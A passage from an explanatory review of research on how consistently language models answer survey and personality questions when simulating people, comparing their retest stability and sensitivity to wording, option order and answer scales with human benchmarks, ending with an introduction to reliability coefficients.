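To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, the transcript of that person's interview and told it to answer as that person. In a second version, they added the person's answers to other survey questions. They ran both versions twice for 200 participants, with identical settings:

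| Measure | Simulation from interview | Simulation from interview and survey | The same 200 people, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, same answer | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Numerical survey items, correlation across people | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Big Five items, same answer | 92% | 91% | 58% |
| Big Five trait scores, correlation across people | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Economic games, same choice | 89% | 87% | 53% |
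| Economic games, correlation across people | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The first row covers 150 items, because Park and colleagues excluded 27 that overlapped with the interview. On these 150, people changed about one answer in five and the simulations about one in twenty. The simulations were also more consistent than people on every other measure in the table. The simulations were less consistent in five psychology experiments, where they repeated 77–78% of their answers. Park and colleagues give no human figure for those experiments.

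The human baseline also depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Participants repeated only 58% of their answers to the personality items, yet their trait scores correlated at 0.88. Each trait score combines several items, so small changes in individual answers partly cancel out. The choice of statistic matters even more in the economic games. Park and colleagues' main measure of people's consistency there compares the pattern of each person's five choices in the first round with the pattern in the second, and gives a correlation of 0.90. As they point out, this mostly reflects which games lead people to hand over larger amounts. When they tested whether the people who gave more than others the first time also did so the second time, the correlation averaged only 0.44, ranging from 0.31 for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma to 0.50 for sending money in a trust game.

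As in the older retests, people were more consistent about facts than about opinions. Across the whole sample, they repeated 85% of their answers about facts and behaviour, 79% on social and moral issues, 78% on politics and 76% when describing themselves, such as how happy they were. The gap between the most and least consistent groups was about five percentage points for ideology and four for income.

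Some of the changed answers were probably real changes of mind. The second round ran from 20 June to 2 August 2024, and Joe Biden dropped out of the presidential race during that time. Events could not change the simulations' answers between runs, so the gap between 80% and 95% is not purely a difference in noise.

### Consistency differs between models

In the first version of their study, Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found no such gap. When they repeated the interview simulations of 100 participants on all 177 survey items, GPT-4o gave the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 81% for the participants themselves. Park and colleagues conclude that whether simulations are more consistent than people depends on the model.

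The two models also received different prompts. GPT-4o had to describe the kind of person who would choose each option and consider why the participant might choose it before answering. Opus 5.5 received a much shorter prompt without these written steps. The extra text gave GPT-4o more chances to diverge from its first run, so the prompt may explain part of its lower consistency.

In their main study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had each model answer only once for each simulated employee, so they needed to know whether one run was enough. To find out, they had the models fill in the 68-item questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 employee profiles, which contained details such as age, education, job level and sector. They requested a temperature of 0.7, but some models do not accept this setting and ran at their default.

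From these runs they calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC) for each model's scale scores, which is the share of variance that comes from differences between simulated people. The ICC ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. Among OpenAI's models, the smaller ones were much less consistent, with GPT-5.4 at 0.93, its "mini" version at 0.67 and "nano" at 0.56. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73, below the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.91. The standard version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.87 and its reasoning version 0.79. This is consistent with sampled reasoning adding variation, but a single pair of models is weak evidence.

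These coefficients may understate how steady the models are, because simulated employees' answers varied much less than real employees' answers, and less variation between respondents lowers an ICC. For the median model, the standard deviation of answers was 55% of the human figure on work performance items and 47% on work engagement items. If a model's scores have half the standard deviation of people's scores, they have a quarter of the variance. With an ICC of 0.87, noise makes up 13% of that quarter, or about 3% of the human variance. For people with a reliability of 0.78, noise makes up 22% of the human variance.

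### How good are the human benchmarks?

The figure of 0.78 is the human benchmark that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used. They report that 23 of 31 models reached or exceeded it, and conclude that most models are at least as reliable on a retest as a real person. (Their detailed results list 30 models, of which 22 did so, because one had too few complete sets of answers.)

This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. The benchmark is a pooled figure from published retests of other people. The Lithuanian employees whom the models imitated were never retested, having filled in an anonymous questionnaire once, in the spring of 2020. The people in the published retests may have been more or less varied than these 30 profiles, and that variation affects an ICC. People's engagement with their work can also change between tests, whereas the model's profile stayed the same through all 20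 runs. A model that scores 0.79 may therefore be noisier than the people it imitates. The ICCs are better suited to their intended use, which was to judge whether a single run is adequate. They suggest that it is for most of the models but not for the least consistent ones.

Park and colleagues have a much better benchmark, because the same people answered the same items as their simulations. The main doubt is whether two weeks is the right gap. To check, they compared their results with the reliabilities that Hout and Hastings had estimated from General Social Survey panels with interviews two years apart. The two studies shared 131 items. Items that were unreliable in the long panels also tended to be inconsistent over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two sets of estimates. But the two-week correlations were higher on average, at 0.81 compared with 0.73, and they exceeded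 the published reliability for 108 of the items. The differences followed a pattern:

| Type of item | Number of items | Correlation over two weeks | Reliability in the long panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and family attitudes | 9 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Confidence in leaders of institutions | 13 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Public spending | 16 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Sex, sexuality and abortion | 13 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
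| Demographic facts | 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Family origin | 2 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

In the classical model, a two-week correlation should never be higher than the reliability, because real changes in opinion can only lower the correlation. Park and colleagues infer that few opinions really changed, and that people either remembered some of their first answers or answered more consistently because they were filling in a form online instead of talking to an interviewer.

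The online form looks like the weaker explanation. If it made people more careful, their answers about family background should also have been more consistent. Those answers were less consistent, although that comparison rests on just two items. Temporary views are another possibility, since they make answers more consistent over short gaps than over long ones.

If any of these explanations is right, the 80% benchmark overestimates how reliably people answer. That would strengthen the finding that Opus 5.5 simulations are more consistent than people, since they beat even this benchmark. GPT-4o, which nearly matched it, may also have been more consistent than people.

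The same problem affects Bang and colleagues' claim that a ten-day retest gives a lower bound on people's reliability. Real changes of opinion lower the correlation, but memory can raise it, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that the upward effects are stronger over a couple of weeks. Bang and colleagues also used different gaps for different surveys, so "human level" means consistency over ten days in one survey and over two years in another. The two-year standard is easier for a simulation to meet.

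### Noise that looks like diversity

A simulated public can also be too inconsistent, and this raises its score on some standard measures of quality. Bang and colleagues found this problem with the common remedies for simulated people who follow their party's line too closely. These remedies include raising the temperature, reminding the model that real people hold mixed views, and giving each simulated person a life story.

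In their main test, Bang and colleagues used 14 policy items that a group of Americans had answered twice, ten days apart. They calculated the reliability of two open models, Qwen and Gemma, from the probabilities of the answers, then divided it by the human retest correlation. Using probabilities avoids the chance variation of a small number of runs, but it captures only the randomness in drawing the final answer, since the models did not write out any reasoning.

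Bang and colleagues tuned each remedy on a separate half of the sample, and on Qwen the remedies then reached 33–59% of the human level. Simulated people with a plain demographic profile reached only 52%, so the remedies did not cause the whole shortfall. Raising the temperature reduced this to 34%, one type of backstory to 33%, and instructions to be diverse to 42–44%. The figure rose to 59% when each respondent was matched to a life story that the model had written without knowing who it was for. Gemma was much steadier, with plain profiles reaching 98% of the human level and remedies between 61% and 98%.

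Low reliability makes opinions appear to change when they haven't. Bang and colleagues counted how often two answers from one respondent fell on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. This happened in 8.1% of cases for real people over ten days, and in 14.9–18.1% for people simulated with Qwen, depending on the remedy used. A researcher who surveyed the simulated people twice would therefore see about twice as much change as among real people.

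Noise can make a simulation look more realistic. Suppose that people's views on taxes and veterans' care correlate at 0.20, but a model's simulated people always follow the party line, producing a correlation of 0.40. If random answering then reduces the reliability of both items from 1 to 0.5, the observed correlation halves to 0.20, matching the human figure even though the simulated opinions are as partisan as before.

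Bang and colleagues therefore compare methods at matched reliability, so that a method cannot improve its score by answering at random. They vary the temperature from high to very low, which "sharpens" the probabilities until each simulated person nearly always gives their most likely answer. For each method, they measure the error in the correlations across this range, then compare the errors at the point where reliability is 90% of the human level.

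Comparing the methods at matched reliability changes their ranking. Bang and colleagues' own method gives each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and specific disagreements with their party, which stay the same each time the person answers. At the settings chosen for each method, its error on Qwen was 1.68, within the remedies' range of 1.46 to 1.87. At matched reliability, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. Two samples of real people differ by 1.10, so there was still room for improvement. Bang and colleagues' method had the lowest error in all six combinations of model and survey, but in one of them the result was fragile, holding in only 76% of random half-samples.

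Sharpening alone did not fix the older methods. It made their simulated people consistent, but those in each party then converged on the same set of answers. In 16 of 36 cases, no amount of sharpening could bring an older method up to 90% of human reliability. Bang and colleagues designed both the winning method and the comparison, so an independent test would be useful. Reliability should be matched whichever method wins, because a score that can be improved by adding noise is a poor measure of realism.

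All of these figures come from repeating an identical prompt. When Bang and colleagues reworded the questions for the retest, every method lost some reliability. Their own method retained the most, with 90% of the human level on Qwen, compared with 86% or less for the others.

### When extra stability helps

When the goal is to predict a person's answer, a simulation benefits from being more consistent than the person. Suppose someone says "yes" to a question 80% of the time. A simulation that always says "yes" will match their answer 80% of the time, while one that says "yes" on a random 80% of occasions will match it only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The more consistent simulation will therefore score higher on any test that counts correct predictions.

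A model can also give the same answer every time without being confident in it. Park and colleagues separately asked Opus 5.5 for the probability that each of 200 participants would choose each option. Those probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. But when the same kinds of simulation had to choose a single answer, they almost always repeated it from run to run. Researchers who want to measure the uncertainty of such a prediction should ask for probabilities, because the variation between runs will make it look far too certain.

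When a model simulates a survey panel, however, too much stability is a failure. With Bang and colleagues' method, the answers of people simulated on Gemma crossed the middle of the scale in only 0.4% of cases, about a twentieth of the human rate. A researcher using them to plan a study of changing opinions would expect answers to waver very little, and might recruit too few people to distinguish a real effect from ordinary wavering. The best simulation would change its answers as often as people do, and for the same respondents and items.

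When a model answers as itself, or does a job such as grading essays, there is little reason to want human levels of noise. Two identical essays should get the same grade. But if a grade changes from run to run, the user can at least see that the decision was close, whereas repeating the question doesn't reveal a stable mistake. Many of the errors in Park and colleagues' simulations were stable in this way, since the version with interview and survey data repeated 95% of its answers but matched the real person on only 73%.

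A model can also be consistent without resembling people in other respects. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each model on how closely its simulated employees resembled the real ones, using features such as the distribution of answers and the correlations between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most consistent models, with an ICC of 0.93, but ranked last of the 37 models on resemblance. MiniMax M2.7 ranked second on resemblance, although its ICC of 0.76 was slightly below the human benchmark.

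### Do the explanations of human inconsistency apply?

Of the three accounts of why people change their answers, Zaller and Feldman's is the most similar to sampling from a model. In their account, a person's answers vary because they come from a lasting mix of considerations, while a model's vary because they come from a fixed set of probabilities. The similarity is greatest when a model writes out its reasons first, because different runs may bring up different reasons. It is weaker when the model only outputs a number, since a 70% probability of "yes" does not mean that the model contains seven reasons in favour and three against. A person's answers will also be more alike when they are close together in time, because a worry that is on someone's mind on Monday may well still be there on Friday, whereas separate runs of an unchanged model are independent however far apart they are.

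Converse's non-attitudes, where people without an opinion pick an answer at random, would appear in a model as probabilities spread evenly over the options. Researchers can look for this more directly than Converse could. In the earlier example, three interviews could not distinguish a public of 400 people with firm opinions and 600 who answered at random from one in which everyone had an opinion but gave the wrong answer about 18% of the time. Twenty independent answers from each person would distinguish them. In the first public, 400 people would give the same answer all 20 times, and most of the others would split their answers fairly evenly. In the second, the typical person would give one answer about 16 times and the other about four times. Researchers can't get 20 independent answers to the same question from a person, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė collected this kind of data from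 models. With open models, researchers can read the probabilities directly instead of repeating the question.

Achen's account is harder to apply because it assumes that respondents have real opinions that vague questions fail to capture. For most models, there is no independent record of those opinions. Simulated respondents can be an exception, because the researcher may have written the opinion into the prompt. One of Bang and colleagues' simulated people is a strong Democrat whose views on taxes are noticeably more conservative than those of people with similar politics. The model has to turn that description into a number from 1 to 7, and more than one number would fit. Bang and colleagues cite Achen in explaining their design, which gives people with little interest in politics unusual but stable opinions. They add that people with weaker party loyalties were no less consistent than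 others in their human data.

Simulated respondents also vary for a reason that none of the three accounts covers. A profile such as "45-year-old manager in finance" fits many people, including some who love their job and some who hate it. If the model's probabilities reflect that variety, running the prompt twice is like interviewing two different managers, and the real differences between them appear in the data as one person's inconsistency.

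Giving Qwen more detailed profiles, which should reduce this problem, helped only slightly. Simulated people with plain demographic profiles had 52% of human reliability, and adding values, political interest and positions on specific issues raised that to 54%. Sharpening brought it to 95%. Either most of Qwen's variation had another cause, or the longer profiles still left too much about each person unspecified.

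Clarifying the question would help to separate these explanations. If vague wording is the cause, a clearer version should reduce the spread of answers. Clearer wording should make little difference if the model has no leaning either way, or if the profile contains too little information about the person.

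## How wording, option order and answer scales change answers

Repeating an identical prompt measures only random variation. Changing a question's wording, the order of its options or its answer scale can also push answers in a particular direction. Survey researchers call this a response effect and study it mainly with split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question. These experiments have found that changing one word can shift people's answers a lot, while some other changes have little effect. Language models are sensitive to some of the changes that affect people, but also to some that should make no difference.

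### What moves people's answers

In the best-known split-ballot experiment, which Rugg published in 1941, some Americans said whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, and others said whether it should forbid them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, report that 62% would not allow the speeches but only 46% would forbid them, although the two answers amount to the same policy. CBS News gives the figures as 75% and 54%, probably because it leaves out people with no opinion. Other small changes have had effects of varying size:

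| Change | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first about American reporters in communist countries (1948) | 37% would admit communist reporters | 73% would, after the other question |
| Adding "the freedom" to a question about a speech against religion (1974) | 65.8% would allow it | 71.7% would, with the added words |

People who have just said that a communist country should let American reporters in find it harder to refuse communist reporters the same access, apparently because refusing would seem unfair.

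An answer scale can influence people by suggesting what is normal. Klein and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which people reported how much television they watched each day. The highest option on one scale was "more than two and a half hours". The lowest option on the other was "up to two and a half hours", and all the rest were higher. Fewer people who used the first scale reported watching more than two and a half hours. When the middle option is removed from a scale, people who would have chosen it tend to choose a moderate answer rather than an extreme one. When a scale offers both "don't know" and a middle option, people without a view tend to divide between the two.

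In written surveys, people tend to favour options near the top of a list. They also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which researchers call acquiescence. Faculti's *item wording and response scales in personality inventories* summarizes an experiment in which simpler wording reduced acquiescence, especially among less educated people, but removing the middle of the scale did not. This suggests that some people agree partly because they find the statement hard to understand.

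Klein and colleagues reran the experiments on speeches, reporters and television, along with tests of ten other psychological effects, on 6,344 people in 36 samples. All three effects reappeared, and the difference between allowing and forbidding was larger than in 1941. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) note in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that the effect of question order was statistically significant in only 36% of the samples. But the samples differed from one another no more than chance would predict, so many were probably too small to detect the effect.

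Silber and colleagues repeated the question about speeches against religion with 23,370 people in 11 countries. Adding "the freedom" raised support by 2.8 percentage points in the United States, about half the 1974 effect, and by 3.5 to 8.0 points in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. It made no clear difference in the other six countries. One reason may be that 79–94% of people would allow the speech without the extra words, which left little room for an increase. Silber and colleagues also found that the effect was larger in countries where people value freedom more, although they could compare only eight countries on this. If they are right, a human baseline from one country may not apply in another.

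Comparisons between groups may hold up even when wording changes the totals. Across the 11 countries, support under one wording correlated at 0.90 with support under the other. But in American national samples, Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that while some wording changes mainly moved the totals, others, including changes in the tone of a word, could also alter the correlation between opinions and education.

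### Group shifts and individual switching

In a split-ballot experiment, each person answers only one version of the question. The results show how much the overall answers differ between versions, but not how many people would change their answer if they were asked both. Researchers testing language models often count these changes, because they can give both versions to the same model.

These two quantities can be very different. Among people with an opinion in Rugg's experiment, 75% would not allow the speeches and 54% would forbid them. If 1,000 people had answered both versions, any of these results would fit those totals:

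| Pattern | Against the speeches both times | Against only under "allow" | Against only under "forbid" | For permitting them both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible switching | 540 | 210 | 0 | 250 | 79% |
| Unrelated answers | 405 | 345 | 135 | 115 | 52% |
| Most possible switching | 290 | 460 | 250 | 0 | 29% |

If a share *p* of people choose an answer under one wording and a share *q* choose it under the other, the share who switch is at least |*p* − *q*| and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. Even when *p* and *q* are equal, many people may have switched in opposite directions.

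Some people who change their answer when a question is reworded would have changed it anyway. In the General Social Survey retests, about 15–20% of people gave a different answer to an attitude question when asked it again in the same words. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers need to question two groups twice, changing the wording for only one group. The extra changes in that group's answers are then due to the wording.

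The same correction applies to a model that samples its answers at random. If option *i* has probability *pᵢ* under one wording and *qᵢ* under the other, then

agreement across wordings = average repeat agreement − ½ × Σ(*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²

where repeat agreement is how often the model gives the same answer twice to one wording. Suppose a model says yes 70% of the time under one wording and 50% under the other. Its repeat agreement is 58% for the first wording and 50% for the second, an average of 54%. Its agreement across wordings is 50%. A tester who saw only the last figure might blame the wording for all of the inconsistency, when it accounts for just four percentage points.

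Many testers avoid this problem by recording only the model's most likely answer. But this can exaggerate the effect of wording when two answers are almost equally likely. If a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the recorded answer flips to "no".

### Changes that barely move people

Some researchers have given the same people several versions of an item. PIE Lab, a psychology research group, asked 975 people to rate how accurately 38 adjectives described them, on a six-point scale. Some saw only the adjective, such as "calm", and others saw "Am calm", "Tend to be calm" or "Am someone who tends to be calm". About five minutes later, everyone rated the same adjectives again with the four wordings mixed together. Two weeks later, about 880 of them rated the adjectives a third time, in the wording they had seen first.

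When the wording stayed the same, PIE Lab found that answers correlated at 0.85 after five minutes and 0.78 after two weeks. Longer, more specific wordings were not more reliable, although the researchers had expected them to be. According to PIE Lab's *response style*, the largest difference in average answers between two versions of an adjective was only 0.18 points, for "Am lively" and "Am someone who tends to be lively". Wording accounted for only about 0.04% of the variation in answers.

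The variances suggest that these small average shifts don't hide much individual switching. In the second round, about three-quarters of the adjectives appeared in a different wording from the first. Across the 31 adjectives in the main analysis, the variance within each person's pair of answers was about 0.26, compared with a total variance of 1.84. That implies a correlation of roughly 1 − 0.26/1.84, or 0.86, no lower than the 0.85 for identical wordings.

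Memory probably helped keep answers consistent, because all four versions contain the same adjective and people had seen it only minutes before. People who did well on a word-recall task also gave more consistent answers, with a correlation of 0.89 for those one standard deviation above average and 0.82 for those one below. Adding "tend to be" is also a much smaller change than replacing "not allow" with "forbid". The study shows that people's answers can stay almost the same after rewording, but it doesn't show that this holds for every rewording that looks harmless.

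*Can't Make it Better nor Worse* compared three versions of the items in a whole test and similarly found no large or consistent effect on reliability.

### Do models shift as people do?

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models show the response effects known from people. They rewrote questions from Pew Research Center polls in ways designed to produce five such effects: acquiescence, a difference between "allow" and "forbid" wordings, a preference for options near the top, the effect of adding "don't know" to a scale with a middle option, and the effect of removing that middle option. They also made versions with three kinds of misspelling, which they expected to leave people's answers unchanged. In one, they scrambled all the letters of a word except the first and last.

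Tjuatja and colleagues used 2,578 pairs of questions. They collected 50 answers to each question from each of nine models at a temperature of 1, then measured how far the answers moved within each pair in the direction expected from people. The models, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, are now several generations old.

No model matched the human pattern on all five effects, but some shifted their answers as people do. Llama 2 70B came closest. It was the largest base model in the test, meaning a model that has learned to continue text but has not been trained further to follow instructions. Models trained with human feedback also tended to move towards moderate answers when the middle option was removed from a scale, in most cases more strongly than the base models did.

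Misspellings, which supposedly do not affect people's answers, also significantly changed the answers of all nine models. There were 15 such tests per model, so chance alone could produce at least one significant result for about half of the models, but it is unlikely to explain all nine. Training on human feedback seemed to make this problem worse. In 27 cases, a misspelling had a significant effect on both a Llama 2 base model and its chat version, which had received this training. The effect was larger in the chat version in 21 of those cases. On average, it was 68% larger.

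Tjuatja and colleagues found that chat models were less likely than base models to change their answers when the wording invited agreement or one verb replaced another. People's answers do shift with such changes, so a simulated public that gave the same answers to "forbid" and "not allow" would mislead a researcher testing a questionnaire.

It is also hard to tell how stable these models' answers were. Tjuatja and colleagues averaged the shifts over all the questions of each type, so shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, much as they do in a split-ballot experiment. A model could change its answers to many questions and still show no overall effect. Small effects were also harder to detect for swapping "allow" and "forbid", which had only 40 pairs of questions, than for option order, which had 271.

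Two further results count against the idea that the models were imitating human psychology. Earlier research found that people with firm opinions are less affected by wording, but the models' uncertainty about a question did not consistently predict how much their answers shifted. Matching public opinion also did not guarantee human-like reactions, since two versions of GPT-3.5 matched the polls almost equally well but reacted very differently to the changes.

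### Reversed questions

A model that understands a question should usually change its answer when the question is reversed. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* by asking 17 models whether they agreed with 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires. They recorded each model's most likely valid answer at temperature 0.

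The first tests changed the format of the prompt. When a question mark replaced the colon at the end, the 15 models in this comparison kept an average of only 60% of their answers. However, many of the lost answers were failures to give a valid answer. Llama 2 13B gave a valid answer to only 3% of the questions in the new format, and Falcon-7B stopped giving valid answers altogether when a single space followed the colon. These failures are serious for anyone using the models, but they are different from changes of opinion. The strongest models were already much steadier, and GPT-4 kept 88–95% of its answers across the format changes.

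When Shu and colleagues then changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", most models kept more than 70% of their answers. Many also did well when the options became "True" and "False". The models did much worse when the researchers reversed a statement's meaning by inserting a word such as "not" or by rephrasing it. A consistent model should then give the opposite answer, but 10 of the 15 models did so about half the time or less, no better than answering at random.

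Acquiescence would produce this pattern. A model that answers yes to everything scores 100% for consistency when the options change places and 0% when the statement is reversed, so the first score is hard to interpret without the second. BLOOMZ-1B1 came close to this, with high consistency across answer labels but low consistency under reversal. Asking a model to act as "a normal person" made its answers to reversed statements less consistent on average.

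Shu and colleagues assumed people would be consistent but did not test any. Rugg's experiment gives a rough comparison, because "forbid" reverses the meaning of "allow" without using a negative word. Among people with an opinion, no more than 79% could have answered both versions consistently, and the true figure could have been as low as 29%. The question is famous because its effect is so large, so it does not show how people would do on all 693 statements, but it shows that 100% is the wrong standard for at least some of them.

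Psychologists find similar problems in questionnaires that mix direct and reversed items. In *The Ephemeral Nature of Wording Effects*, Ponce, Torres Irribarra and colleagues used well-known scales of self-esteem and optimism to look for the individual respondents responsible. They confirmed that wording effects are common in scales that mix the two kinds of item. Models may therefore share the weakness of a low score on reversed items with some people.

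More complicated reversals can make the comparison even harder. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 14 open models and GPT-4 whether insurance would cover a loss in 138 scenarios, such as damage to a GPS device under a policy that covers car accessories. They put each question in nine forms, including one where the model had to say whether it disagreed with the statement that the customer was not covered. Small changes to the question could lead to very different conclusions. This matters because a US federal judge has already consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and a party to a case could choose the wording that gave the answer it wanted.

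Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with 1,338 people's judgments on the scenarios and found at best a moderate correlation. But those people had answered only one form of the question, with "can't decide" as a third option. The comparison shows that the models' answers were a poor indication of people's judgments, but not whether people would have been consistent across all nine forms. A double negative would probably have confused some people too.

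### Newer tests of answer scales

In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of answer scales. They paired each of 1,235 opinion questions with five rewordings of its scale and six orders of its options. The changes affected the words, the number of options and which end of the scale came first. The team also varied how the prompt labelled the options. They tested eight open models from four families, in base and instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

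The base models favoured options near the start, were influenced by the labels, and sometimes failed to answer in the required format. In some cases, their answer to the same question moved from one side of the scale to the other. Instruction tuning cut the variation in answers by about half and allowed models to treat scales with the same meaning as equivalent.

This seems to contradict Tjuatja and colleagues, who found that chat models reacted more strongly than base models to misspellings. But the two studies changed different things, and a model may get better at recognizing that two scales mean the same thing while still changing its answers when a word is scrambled. The older study also tested only three pairs of base and chat models, all from one family, so its result may not apply to newer models.

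Kandlinger and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models became more consistent under random option orders when the options had no labels. With labels, a model has to connect each option's text to a letter or number, and it may be biased towards a particular label. If it is biased towards "A", moving an option from A to C can change its answer even though the option's text is the same. People may also favour the top of a list, but if a model shows this pattern, a tester still has to check whether the position or the label is responsible.

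The position and labels of answer options can make a model appear to have an opinion when it has none. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research which found that models' survey answers depend strongly on both, and that adjusting for them moves the answers towards an even spread over the options. Suppose a model chooses A 70% of the time, whichever of two answers is labelled A. If the tester uses only one order, the model appears to have a clear preference, but if the tester uses both orders equally, each answer is chosen half of the time.

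Small changes to the general instructions seem to matter less, at least when their main point stays the same. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested four versions of an instruction to be a consistent survey respondent, some with extra advice about values or personality, and found only small differences between them. Telling the models to be inconsistent did affect their answers, which shows that they were responding to the instruction. However, all four versions contained the word "consistent", so this was a fairly easy test of robustness to rewording.

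Rewording questions can change models' overall results while leaving comparisons between models intact. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini reword almost 53,000 test questions five times each, then gave them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Similarly, Silber and colleagues found that countries kept roughly the same order when the wording of the question about free speech changed. However, a lower benchmark score is a loss of accuracy because the questions have correct answers, while a shift in opinion can't be read that way because neither wording reveals the correct opinion.

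There is less evidence on the strongest commercial models, because Kandlinger and colleagues tested only open models and the commercial models in the older experiments have since been replaced. The results show that instruction tuning can greatly reduce some kinds of inconsistency, but not how much remains in the best current systems.

### When are two wordings equivalent?

All these tests assume that a model should answer two versions of a question the same way, or in exactly opposite ways if one reverses the other. Logic alone can't justify that assumption. Forbidding a speech is the same policy as not allowing it, but many people treat the two differently, perhaps because "forbid" sounds harsher. If a model does the same, its answers may reflect a real difference in how people use the words.

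Some pairs of wordings are not logically equivalent. In Tjuatja and colleagues' example of the contrast between allowing and forbidding, one version describes voting as a privilege that the state can limit if citizens don't meet certain requirements, and the other describes it as a fundamental right that nobody should forbid in any way. Each version combines two claims, so someone who regards voting as a right but would deny it to prisoners could reasonably answer yes or no to either.

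Changing the answer format can also change the question. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for turning multiple-choice questions into agreement scales. In one example, Sandra and David both work in a biology building, and the original question is which of them is the scientist. In the new version, respondents rate how strongly they agree that David is the scientist, on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale has no middle option, so a respondent who thinks there is too little information to tell has to lean one way or the other.

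Adding a few words to a survey item can change its meaning. PIE Lab's *wording effects* points out that "active" or "warm" could describe how someone feels at the moment, while "tend to be active" clearly refers to a lasting trait. PIE Lab had to run an experiment to learn that the average answers were very similar.

Testers increasingly use language models to write paraphrases, because people are too slow to produce thousands of them. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had human judges check whether each of 4,452 paraphrases written by two models made only the requested change, kept the original meaning and sounded natural. Quality was uneven, so the researchers built automatic filters to replace the judges and compared the filters' verdicts with the judges'.

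The filters worked well for changes of preposition and for more formal versions, where people approved about 90% of the paraphrases that passed. People approved 67% of the paraphrases that used synonyms. They approved only 43% of those that switched between active and passive voice, partly because the models often added synonyms or deleted relevant content. Some of the rejected paraphrases may have kept their meaning and only sounded odd. Even so, a tester who trusted the filters could mistake the effect of a bad paraphrase for inconsistency in the model. Flawed rewordings might also explain part of the drop in scores that Lunardi and colleagues found, although they did check that the paraphrases preserved the meaning.

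Another approach is to use earlier research on people, but that research may have addressed a different question. Tjuatja and colleagues expected misspellings to leave people's answers unchanged, largely because of work on how people recognize words with their letters out of order. But people who can read a scrambled question might still answer it differently, because they skim it or choose "don't know" to avoid the effort.

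Researchers also disagree about which changes should matter. Tjuatja and colleagues treat option order as something that affects people's answers, while *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* says nearly all answers should stay the same when the options are reversed. Both could be right about their own questions, since order may matter more in opinion polls than in psychological tests. But a model whose answers shifted towards the top of the list would count as humanlike in the first test and fail the second.

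The most direct way to check whether a new wording changes answers is to test it on people. When NORC, the research organization behind the General Social Survey, considered replacing the phrase "Muslim clergyman" in its questions about free speech, it ran an experiment comparing it with "Islamic cleric" and "Islamic religious leader". If the groups give similar answers, the new wording can probably continue the old series of results. But totals can be similar even when individuals would answer the two versions differently, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. A tester who counts a model's switches therefore needs a comparison group of people who have answered both versions. Few tests of models include such a group, although *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) did put its questions to a human sample.

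## Reliability coefficients computed from several items

Most personality and attitude questionnaires ask several items about each trait and add up the answers. Researchers can then estimate reliability from a single sitting, using coefficients of internal consistency. Language models often get high coefficients, but these depend on differences between respondents, and a single model is only one respondent.

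### Alpha, split halves and omega

Suppose five people rate how well four statements about being sociable describe them, from 1 to 5:

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Variance | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 18.0 |

Cronbach's alpha compares the variance of the total with the variances of the *k* items:

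alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total)

If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the total is larger than that sum. Here the item variances add up to 6.4 and the total has a variance of 18, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 6.4/18), or 0.86.

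Split-half reliability is an older method. The researcher divides the items into two halves, adds up each half and correlates the two scores. Items 1 and 3 together correlate at 0.81 with items 2 and 4 together. That is the reliability of a two-item test, and longer tests are more reliable, so the researcher adjusts it with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r)

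This gives 0.89. Comparing items 1 and 2 with items 3 and 4 gives 0.83 for the same answers. Alpha avoids the arbitrary choice of a split because it is in effect an average over all possible splits.

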